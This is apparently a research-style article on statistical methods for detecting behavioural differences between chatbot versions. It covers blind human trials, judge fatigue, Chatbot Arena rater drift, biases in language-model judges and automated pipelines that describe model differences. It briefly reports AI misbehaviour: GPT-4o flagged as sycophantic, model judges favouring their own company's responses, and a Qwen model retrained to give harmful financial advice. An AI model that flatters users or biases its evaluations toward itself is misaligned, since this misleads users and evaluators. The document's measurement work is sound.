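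GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% ties. Leaving out the ties, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, so the vote would not have detected a difference between the models, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference for GPT-4o. But the same evaluators marked GPT-4o as flattering or too agreeable in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. They described GPT-4o as casual and fond of emojis, and GPT-5 as more professional and more likely to end with a follow-up question.

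A lopsided vote shows that people can tell two versions apart, provided the blinding worked. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three models with copies fine-tuned to sound more human. In 2,000 votes on which response was more human-like, people chose the fine-tuned copies between 79.6% and 89.6% of the time. The researchers were asking about the quality they had trained for. If they had asked about helpfulness, for example, the result could have been much closer to even.

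A tester can ask judges to pick the odd one out and to say which they prefer, as long as the questions come in that order. Judges who are asked for a preference first might focus on quality and ignore differences they consider neutral.

### Keeping the judges blind

Judges shouldn't see the model names, and the side on which each version appears should be random for every trial. The person running the session shouldn't know the assignment either, in case they give it away. If one version generates text faster, judges may recognise it by speed, so collecting all the responses in advance and showing them at the same moment is safer. Surge AI streamed its responses live, which can leave such differences visible. Both versions' text should also go through the same display software, because otherwise headings might be formatted for one version but appear as raw symbols for the other.

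Live conversations need further precautions. In *HAL* (2026), participants chatted with two randomly chosen models side by side through an identical interface. They had to exchange at least two turns with each model before choosing the more human-like one. Each person could take part only once, and the system rejected unusually fast submissions. A judge in a live chat can also ask the model its name, so the tester needs to ban that question or discard conversations in which a model names itself.

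Blinding is difficult when cues in the text itself reveal which model wrote it. After GPT-5's release, an anonymous developer built a website where visitors could choose between unlabelled responses from GPT-4o and GPT-5. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that the developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart.

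Removing differences in length and formatting makes sense for a preference vote, because a loyal user of GPT-4o who recognises its style may vote for it out of loyalty rather than for the quality of its responses. A difference test, however, is meant to show whether judges can tell the versions apart. If the update mainly changed length and formatting, removing those differences removes the change. The instruction to be brief is also a new system prompt, so the site compared versions that differed from the ones people used in ChatGPT.

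Selecting pairs of equal length avoids changing the system prompt, but the selected responses may not be typical of either version. If the new version usually writes less, the pairs will match its unusually long responses with the old version's unusually short ones.

It is better to run the test twice, first with the responses as users would see them and then with the suspected cue removed. If judges can tell the versions apart in the first test but do no better than chance in the second, the cue probably accounts for most of what they noticed. If they succeed in both, they are also noticing some other difference. The tester can remove formatting from the finished responses without changing the wording. Length is harder to remove as a cue, because shortening a response also removes content.

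### Blind trials of chatbot versions

Published blind trials of successive chatbot versions are hard to find, and neither of the two from the GPT-5 launch tested whether judges could tell the versions apart. Surge AI's trial has a clear design and reports its totals. The other trial, a website, offered visitors 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then told them which model they had preferred. VentureBeat could report only the results that some visitors posted on social media, and a slight majority of those visitors preferred GPT-5. People who post their results are not a random sample of those who took the test, so the posts are only weak evidence against Surge AI's figures.

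A proper trial would not be especially hard to run. A tester could give each judge sets of three fresh bundles of responses, two from one version and one from the other, and ask for the odd one out. As a control, some sets would contain three bundles from the old version. The tester would choose one of these at random to count as the odd one, and judges should pick it only about a third of the time.

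The closest existing measurement compares people with chatbots. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked more than 3,800 people to read pairs of answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from a GPT model. In some trials the participants had to pick out the AI's answer, and in others the human's.

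| Model that wrote the AI answers | d′ when looking for the AI answer | d′ when looking for the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

With GPT-4, people relied heavily on length, which was a good cue because its answers were much longer than the human ones. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and people did worse. But a simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still identify the human answer 92.5% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 98% against GPT-4. When GPT-5 judged which answers were its own and which were human, its d′ was about 2 in both tasks.

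People can therefore miss a difference that is plainly present in the text. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from the case where the texts contain no usable difference. Judges can perform at chance in either case, but running a classifier or a two-sample test on the same responses can help tell the two apart. If the test finds a clear difference and the judges do not, the change is real but these judges missed it. Other readers, or the same readers after months of daily use, might notice it.

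## How judges' errors, fatigue and changing standards affect the result

Judges skim, get tired and change their minds about what counts as a good answer. Random errors make real differences between the versions harder to detect, and errors that favour one version can make the two seem different when they behave the same.

A judge's habit of picking the first response can create a false difference between versions or hide a real one, depending on the design. Suppose the two versions are identical, and a judge picks the first response without reading in 20% of trials and is equally likely to pick either in the rest. If the old version always comes first, it wins about 60% of the votes, and after a few hundred trials its lead will look like strong evidence of a change. If the order is random, the habit helps each version equally often, and the vote comes out near 50–50. The automatic choices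 then have the same effect as random guesses, which make a real difference harder to detect.

### What lapses cost

A lapse is a trial on which the judge guesses instead of comparing the responses. Let λ be the share of lapses, g the success rate from guessing and p the judge's success rate when paying attention. The overall probability of a correct answer is

(1 − λ)p + λg = g + (1 − λ)(p − g).

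Lapses therefore multiply the judge's excess over chance, p − g, by 1 − λ. The random error in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting an excess half as large takes four times as many trials. In general, lapses multiply the number of trials needed by about 1/(1 − λ)². The table applies this to a triangle test with a d′ of about 1, which takes about 200 trials for 80% power without lapses.

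| Share of lapses (λ) | Correct answers | Trials multiplied by | Triangle tests for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 1 | 200 |
| 10% | 41% | 1.23 | 250 |
| 20% | 40% | 1.56 | 310 |
| 50% | 38% | 4 | 800 |

Lapses can't cause extra false positives in a forced-choice test, because guesses succeed exactly as often as the null hypothesis predicts.

A tester can estimate λ with check trials, which are comparisons that any attentive reader gets right, such as two answers in English and one in French. A third of guesses on a triangle test are correct, so a judge who fails 10% of the check trials is probably guessing on about 15% of them. The rate of guessing on the main trials may be higher, since a judge who is only skimming will still notice an answer in French.

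Fatigue makes λ rise during a session. If tired judges guess half the time, a test with 80% power at the start has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the same difference at the end. A test run late in the session will then probably find no significant difference even when the difference is real.

Answers from tired judges can still be worth collecting. When the tester pools all the trials, an extra trial improves the test as long as 1 − λ, the chance that the judge is not guessing, is more than half its average so far. If judges have been paying attention 90% of the time, more trials help until the judges are guessing on over 55% of them, after which each extra trial weakens the test.

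### Fatigue in tasting and annotation

In *Testing the Sensitivity of Potential Panelists for Wine Taint Compounds*, 34 wine judges tried to pick out the contaminated sample for each of five compounds. Between 56% and 62% succeeded with the first three compounds, but only 44% and 41% with the last two. Only the first three results are significantly better than guessing by a binomial test. The study attributes the drop to fatigue, but the same two compounds always came last, so they may instead have been harder to detect.

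*Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains* found no significant effect of serving order when 65 people each did six triangle tests on the same two wines. They were right 42% of the time overall. With 65 answers at each position in the order, the standard error of the accuracy at each position was about 6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a fall in accuracy from 44% to 40%.

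A panel can also perform badly for a whole day. In *Protecting soymilk flavor and nutrients from photodegradation*, Bianchi, Duncan and colleagues (2015) asked panels to tell soymilk exposed to shop lighting from soymilk wrapped in foil. They could after one day of exposure (p = 0.04) and after eight (p = 0.01), but not after four (p = 0.08). Light damage doesn't repair itself, so the day-four panel probably missed a real difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the people who came that day were less sensitive, and they also think some panellists improved with practice over the five weeks. Such improvement would distort a comparison between early and late sessions in the opposite direction to fatigue.

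The best evidence on reading comes from annotation projects, in which people label many texts. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the tone of about 3,500 Setswana tweets over ten weeks. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they stop thinking about each item. They also worked faster, but their speed had levelled off before agreement fell most steeply.

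The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the students' labels for a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite exams and deadlines, which spread the later work over more days. Agreement of 0.98 might also mean that the students were sitting together and talking, although the procedure called for independent work. In that case, the early agreement would be artificially high and the real decline smaller than it appears.

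People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence, then repeated some of the labelling after the main task. Their agreement with their first labels averaged 0.44 on a similar scale (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for others). If judges rate the old version's responses one month and the new version's the next, a change in the judges can look like a change in the model.

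### Short sessions, balanced order and check trials

The simplest remedy is to stop before judges tire. Bianchi and colleagues gave each person only three triangle tests a day, with water and crackers in between. For long texts, a pilot session with check trials can show how many comparisons judges can make before their accuracy drops.

Balancing the order of comparisons spreads the effect of any remaining fatigue about equally across them. Each type of comparison should come equally often early, midway and late in a session, and the order should differ between judges. Bianchi and colleagues balanced the order of the samples within each test and randomised the order of the tests. If the wine-taint study had done the same, fatigue would have lowered the scores for all five compounds about equally.

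The tester should mix check trials, where the correct answer is known, with the ordinary trials throughout the session. Some should contain planted changes about as subtle as the smallest one worth detecting. If judges miss these late in the session, their "no difference" answers on ordinary trials from that period are inconclusive. The tester should set the rule for excluding judges in advance and base it only on check trials, because excluding people for their answers on ordinary trials can create the result the tester hoped for.

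A judge's standard for calling a pair "different" can change during a session, and same-version pairs make this change visible. Suppose a judge calls 30% of same-version pairs different at the start of a session and 50% at the end. If most of the old–new pairs come late, the judge will call a larger share of them different than of the same-version pairs, even when the versions are identical. Spreading both kinds of pair evenly through the session removes this error.

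A tester can also show each pair in both orders to see whether position affects the judge's answer. In a study of human consistency, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave the two orders to different people so nobody could repeat an answer from memory.

### Many votes from one judge

A judge who dislikes bullet points brings that taste to every vote. Their hundredth vote therefore reveals much less about readers in general than a first vote from someone new. If each judge casts m votes, and two votes by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, then n votes in total are worth about

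n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 votes from 200 people (five each) are worth about 833 independent votes, while 1,000 votes from 10 people (100 each) are worth only 168.

Correlation between votes from the same judge matters less when testing whether the versions differ at all. If the versions are identical and every trial uses fresh responses in random order, no taste or skill can make a judge consistently pick one version. The votes are then independent, even if one judge casts many of them, and the p-value is valid. If the versions differ, the correlation makes estimates look too precise. Ten judges can show that somebody can notice a change, but they are too few to estimate what share of customers would notice or mind it.

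The correlation can also be close to zero. In the study with six triangle tests per person, individual scores varied about as much as they would by chance alone. This suggests that the tasters were about equally skilled, so their repeated answers were worth almost as much as independent ones. When judges differ in skill, the tester can average each judge's votes first, as with repeated responses to one prompt.

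Votes from different people can also be correlated. In the Chatbot Arena study described next, the standard error of the main result was 0.07 when the analysis allowed for correlation among votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when the analysis also allowed for events that affect everyone in the same week, such as news or a change to the website.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

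On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. Each model was either a dated version that its developer had promised not to alter or a model with published weights.

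The study compares each pair only with itself at other times. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

People's choices between the two answers were much more stable than their use of "both are bad". Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds. Its share fell during the first months, when there were few votes, but showed no trend from January to August 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

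Several other explanations could account for the rise, and the study tests them in turn:

- Harder prompts: after adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, the rise was still 1.57 points a month.
- Changes in how the models were hosted: among models whose answers kept a stable length, which suggests that their settings had not changed, the rise was 1.16 points.
- Changes to the website: within the periods between changes, the rise was between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on which changes the analysis counted.
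- A different mix of voters: the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.

Newcomers had also become harsher. With each later month of arrival, a newcomer's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Seeing a strong model on the site did not make a person's next vote harsher. The study's explanation is that people's standards rise slowly as AI in general improves. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" only went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

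Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether people wanted better answers or had learned to notice more flaws. The log contains no text, so nobody can check whether the same answer would have received a harsher verdict later. In either case, someone testing a new version would mistake a change in the judges for a change in the model. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether a model's answers are acceptable, then asks another 1,000 people about the same model three months later. If rejections rise from 17% to 22%, which is roughly Arena's pace, the p-value is below 0.01 even though the model hasn't changed.

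The study also used unchanged models to correct for voters becoming harsher. For each of 18 frequently judged models, it estimated the monthly increase in harshness using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise in "both are bad" votes of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points, and only three models still had a significant rise.

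A company can do the same by asking people to rate a fixed set of saved responses alongside the new ones each time. Saved responses are a stricter reference than Arena's unchanged models, because those models were still answering new prompts. If the old version's responses are available, a simpler method is to have the same judges compare them blind with the new version's, so that both are judged by one standard.

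### Language models as judges

Language models can judge thousands of pairs without tiring, but their verdicts on the same pair can vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. These inconsistencies act like lapses. Repeating the request averages them out but does not remove a bias that recurs in every run.

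*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that judges are less consistent when the responses are similar in quality. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models chose the more relevant of two search results, seeing each pair in both orders. Their two choices conflicted in 24% to over 45% of pairs, and more often when the results were closer in relevance. Responses from two versions of one model are often close in quality, so a judge that is consistent on an ordinary benchmark may be much less consistent when comparing them.

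#### Position, length and tone

Older AI judges often changed their verdict when the responses swapped places. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) separated this bias from ordinary inconsistency by also sending the original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after a swap. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

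GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, but all five of the 2026 judges penalised them. Rewriting a response in an emotional tone still changed verdicts about as much as before, though it may also have made some responses less clear. An update that makes answers longer or more emotional may therefore lose votes even if the answers are no less accurate.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. These were far cheaper than the 2026 judges, but all eight had a position bias. Asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging each option's two probabilities cancels this bias.

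Judges can give more weight to surface features when they compare responses side by side. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used pairs in which the worse response looked polished but did not follow the instructions. GPT-4o-mini identified the better response 78% of the time when it scored each one separately and 68% when it compared them directly. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison was more accurate, at 67% compared with 62%.

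Separate scores are also coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs received identical scores. When one response in a tied pair was actually better, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and it was correct 78.5% of the time.

#### Preference for a judge's own family

Arena (2026), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reports that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. A judge can also favour other models from the same company. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models judged 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, seeing each pair in both orders. The last column of the table shows how much more each judge favoured its own company's models than other companies', after subtracting the preferences of human voters.

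| Judge | Consistent after swapping the order | Same result in three repeats | Preference for own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | +17.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | +12.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | −13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | −3.9 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | +19.3 points |

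The figures for swapped order include verdicts that would have changed even without a swap, so they overstate position bias. Luna's main bias was towards Anthropic's models, which it rated 24.5 points higher than people did, though Luna ran with reasoning turned off. Company names alone therefore don't reliably predict which models a judge will favour.

Part of the apparent self-preference may also come from how researchers measure it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify a flaw in the usual method and estimate that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

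Self-preference cannot make two identical versions appear different, because it favors both equally. It can make a real but harmless change look like a decline, for example when the judge is the old version and the new one writes in a different style. Using judges from several companies helps detect this, but their errors often coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. By the formula for repeated votes, the nine are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

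#### Missing a real improvement

Model judges can also overlook an important correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in responses and had a model revise them with and without feedback from a simulated user. They selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected response in 80.9% of these cases when a small model wrote the revisions, but in only 54.6% when a larger model did. The larger model's remaining errors were probably harder to spot.

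With feedback from real users, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less reliable because another model decided which responses had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. Agreement was high for the planted errors.

#### Swapped order and same-version pairs

Showing a judge every pair in both orders reveals whether its choices depend on the answers' content or their position. Usami, Hara and colleagues did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) with 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same list of requirements. Ideally, the judge would call every pair a tie.

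| Judge | Same answer won in both orders | Same position won in both orders | Winner in one order, tie in the other | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The two smaller judges picked a winner almost every time. Llama nearly always chose by position, while Qwen2.5-14B consistently preferred one answer in almost half the pairs. Some of those preferences may have been reasonable, because two answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in how well they are written.

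All three judges called a tie on every pair of identical, non-empty texts. Exact copies are therefore too easy a test, and the same-version control should use separate responses from that version, as in blinded comparisons with people. The judge's version also has to stay fixed throughout, because a company can update a judge it hosts.

Telling the judge to be more cautious reduces false alarms, but it can hide real differences. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B stopped picking winners among the equivalent answers, but it recognised an answer that met one extra requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore counts a tie as correct when two answers have the same content and as lost sensitivity when one is moderately better. After making the instructions stricter, a tester needs to repeat both the same-version control and the planted-change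 check.

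## Putting an unknown change into words and checking the description

A significant test result, or a panel of judges who can tell two versions apart, shows that the versions differ but not how. A person or a language model can then read some responses and write down what seems different. But anyone who looks for a pattern in 20 pairs of responses will probably find one, even if it doesn't hold for any other pair.

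A description is testable if it leads to a prediction about responses that nobody used to write it. For example, if "the new version is friendlier" is correct, someone who reads a fresh pair of responses, one from each version, and picks the friendlier one should usually pick the new version's. If they pick it only half the time, the description is wrong or too vague to be useful.

### From text collections to VibeCheck

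*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) automated this process for any two collections of text. GPT-3 could read only a few texts at once, so it was given five from each collection and completed a sentence about how they differed. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and the system returned the five candidates that held most often.

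The researchers tested the system on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. A mid-sized GPT-3 model with no verifier came close to a human description in 7% of cases. Adding a verifier trained for the task raised this to 31%, training the GPT-3 model as well raised it to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 model raised it to 76%. The system cut off each candidate description at the first comma or full stop so that the verifier had only one claim to check.

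Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, set aside half of each collection of texts for checking. From 3,296 machine-written descriptions of differences, they picked 21 promising ones, paid people to check them on the held-out texts, and kept 13 after correcting for the number of tests. The model had exaggerated the differences. For example, it estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline than in reviews of Air Canada itself, but the human checkers found a gap of 16 points. One likely reason is that the model made its estimates on the same half of the data used to generate the descriptions.

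*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to two language models answering the same prompts. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired responses and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which response in each new pair is further along each scale. They see every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops a scale if the two judges rarely agree or if the average verdict, which runs from −1 to 1, is within 0.05 of zero. It then looks for further scales in the pairs it still cannot attribute to the right model.

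Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena. A simple classifier identified which model wrote which response 80% of the time using VibeCheck's scales, and 72% of the time using ten scales that GPT-4o had listed in advance. VibeCheck's scales were no better than GPT-4o's list at predicting which response people preferred.

The weak point is the fixed cutoff of 0.05. Suppose the two models are identical and half the verdicts are ties. The average verdict would then pass the cutoff by chance almost half the time with 100 pairs and about 1 time in 40 with 1,000 pairs. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs can produce different scales.

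### Proposing and checking a description

The pipeline that Pope and colleagues published in May 2026 uses p-values instead of a fixed cutoff. It has seven steps.

1. Sort the prompts into groups on related subjects. Persona comes with its own categories, and the researchers used embeddings to group the prompts in BOLD and TruthfulQA.
2. Collect responses to the same prompts from both versions, then split them by prompt into one set for writing descriptions and another for checking them.
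3. For each group, show a strong model (GPT-5 in the experiments) 20 responses from each version, and ask for a description of the difference in at most 100 words. The instructions tell it to focus on content more than style.
4. Give a cheaper model the description and one held-out response with its prompt, but not the name of the version that wrote it. This model scores the response from 0 to 100 according to how well it fits the description of the old version. Repeat this for between 80 and 400 responses, half from each version.
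5. Use a Mann–Whitney test to check whether the old version's responses tend to score higher.
6. Correct the p-values for the number of descriptions tested.
7. Have a model summarise the themes that recur in the surviving descriptions.

The Mann–Whitney test calculates how often chance alone would produce an AUC at least as high as the one observed. Suppose four old responses score 80, 70, 60 and 55, and four new ones score 65, 40, 30 and 20. The old response scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight scores old and the rest new, and 4 of them give an AUC at least this high, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

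The test is one-sided because a description also has to attribute each behaviour to the right version. Some descriptions of the TruthfulQA responses were ambiguous about which version did what, and the scoring model mixed up the two. Their AUCs fell below 0.5, so the pipeline rejected them, although they may have described real differences.

With N held-out responses, a single description needs an AUC of about 0.5 + 1.64/√(3N) for a p-value below 0.05. This threshold is 0.59 for 120 responses and 0.55 for 400.

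### Correcting for many descriptions

The three prompt banks together produce 200 descriptions. If all 200 were useless, about ten would still have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction would prevent this by lowering the threshold to 0.00025, but it would also miss many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported discoveries that are false (a run that reports nothing counts as zero). To keep this rate at or below q, the tester sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with (i/M) × q. The tester then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and keeps its description and all those earlier in the list. Here is an invented example with five descriptions and q = 0.05.

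| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Keep |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Keep |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Keep |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No | Reject |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | Reject |

The second description misses its own threshold, but the tester keeps it because the third one passes. The tester would have kept four descriptions with no correction and only one with Bonferroni.

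Whether a description passes therefore depends on the results for the others, and a narrow change is harder to confirm when it is the only one. When Pope and colleagues tested a Llama model retrained on another model's written reasoning, 108 of the 135 Persona descriptions passed. The p-value threshold for the weakest of these was 0.04 (108/135 × 0.05), and an AUC of 0.59 was enough to meet it. If only one description had reflected a real difference, it would have needed a p-value of about 0.0004 and an AUC of about 0.68.

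If the two versions are identical, every discovery is false, so the procedure should report any difference in at most 5% of runs. This makes it easy to interpret a control that runs the whole pipeline on two copies of the same version.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways, but descriptions of the same two models overlap in ways that are hard to predict. A variant called eBH works under any dependence by replacing p-values with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. One way to convert a p-value is E = 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.004 becomes about 7.9. eBH can keep k of M descriptions only if the k-th largest e-value is at least M/(kq). In the example above, keeping just one description would require an e-value of 100, so basic eBH would discard all five.

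In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the behaviour of a single model, which poses the same statistical problem as comparing two. Without such safeguards, existing methods that rely on a language model to find patterns had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. Checking the patterns on fresh responses with a more powerful form of eBH reduced the rate to around the target of 10%, but yielded 36% fewer true discoveries, on average, for the same number of queries. Their own method, DISCO, found more true patterns than eBH with the same guarantee, partly because the tester doesn't have to decide in advance how many patterns to test.

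### What the pipeline found

Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to play 36 characters and ran the pipeline four times for each. In all 144 runs, at least one description identified the character. This is a lenient standard, because each run produced up to 35 descriptions from prompts on other themes. With 35 descriptions per run, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated descriptions would find at least one match in 83% of runs. The share of off-topic themes whose descriptions identified the character is therefore more informative. It averaged 65% and was lowest, at 10%, for an opponent of LGBTQ rights, probably because Gemini tended to avoid playing the part.

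Another model decided which descriptions matched. On a sample of 60, it agreed with one researcher 83% of the time and with another 77%. The two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

The next table combines the results from the three prompt banks for the real modifications. The first AUC column covers new prompts from the group that produced the description, and the second covers prompts from other groups in the same bank. The ranges show how the averages differed between banks.

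| Modification | Descriptions that passed (of 200) | AUC in the same group | AUC in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 146 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Direct edits to ten facts | 91 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 11 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.54–0.55 |

A broad change can produce a similar description in dozens of groups, so these totals aren't counts of separate changes. To limit repetition, the pipeline's instructions to the describing model list the themes it has already covered. When Pope and colleagues removed this list for the model with edited facts, the average number of Persona descriptions that passed rose from 15 to 24, but their wording overlapped slightly more.

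The totals also depend on the scoring model. For the training on written reasoning, three scoring models validated an average of 53, 53 and 45 descriptions per bank. For the Harry Potter training, the same models averaged 3.3, 0.3 and 0.7, so a tester using the second or third model would have found almost no side effects of that training.

Nobody would have thought to test for some of the differences. When given BOLD prompts about actors and other entertainers, the model with edited facts often described these people as political figures, such as exiles or prisoners, with links to the Soviet Union or Albania. One of the ten edits had changed the city where a person died to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and Pope and colleagues suspect that the edits spilled over into other subjects. The description of this behaviour had an AUC of 0.88 on entertainers but only 0.56 on other groups.

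Writing and checking a description cost about $0.09, or roughly $18 for all 200, not counting the cost of generating the responses.

### What a validated description establishes

A description that passes has helped one model tell the versions apart on new prompts of the same kind, but it may still miss the main change. In the experiment with characters, the descriptions that did not identify the character still had an average AUC of 0.90. Most of them described related but less specific traits.

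A description may also contain false claims. The pipeline selects descriptions that help the scoring model tell the two versions' responses apart, and a description that lists several differences gives it more ways to do so. According to one description of the model trained on written reasoning, the original digressed, made sweeping claims and occasionally approved of harmful statements, while the new version analyzed step by step, was open and stated ethical limits. If step-by-step reasoning were the only real difference, the scoring model could still identify the new version's responses, and the description would pass the check despite its false claims about ethics.

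Shortening a description can show whether its details matter. Pope and colleagues condensed some of their descriptions by hand and tested them again. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for a description about narcissism, so the missing details had helped the scoring model. For one about LGBTQ rights, it went from 0.73 to 0.75, so the details had added nothing. A more thorough check is to split a description into single claims, test each on fresh responses, and include all the new p-values in the correction for multiple tests.

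Both versions receive the same prompts under the same settings, so their answers can differ only because of the versions themselves or chance. Reviews of two airlines, by contrast, may differ because the airlines have different passengers. However, the test doesn't show how the traits in a description are related. For example, a new version may seem less friendly only because its answers are shorter and leave less room for pleasantries.

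The AUC is also a poor measure of how much a rare behaviour has changed. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two Gemini versions, tables appeared in 0.7% of responses from the stable version and 13.9% from the preview, but a scoring model that detected every table and used no other information would have an AUC of only 0.57.

### Language-model descriptions and sparse-autoencoder features

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of finding descriptions, both of which need only the text of the responses. They collected one response from each version to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts and used another 500 prompts to check the descriptions.

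In the method that uses only language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses to each prompt. Software groups similar differences, ignoring which version each one refers to, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence. The method then attributes the behaviour to whichever version showed it more often, and drops the group if that version accounts for less than 65% of the cases.

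The other method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the symbols that make up a table. A single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the responses of both versions, and the method counts how many responses from each version activate each feature. Gemini then describes the features whose counts differ most. This works even when the versions under test are closed models, because the features come from the reader.

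Researchers can also apply SAEs directly to the two models being compared, but this creates another risk of false discoveries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a feature that seems to exist only in the retrained model may also be present in the original in a different form.

To check a description, a judge reads both responses to a held-out prompt and decides which one shows the behaviour more, or that neither does. Kempf and colleagues report two numbers:

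- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the responses.
- Accuracy is the share of those picks that match the description's prediction, where 50% is chance.

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right version scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt and points to the right version 55% of the time. A tester looking for rare but serious changes would want to find the first kind, but the score does not distinguish it from the second.

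The table shows some of the descriptions from two of the comparisons. The Qwen model had received further training on risky financial advice.

| Comparison | Method | Description | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Language model | The retrained model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
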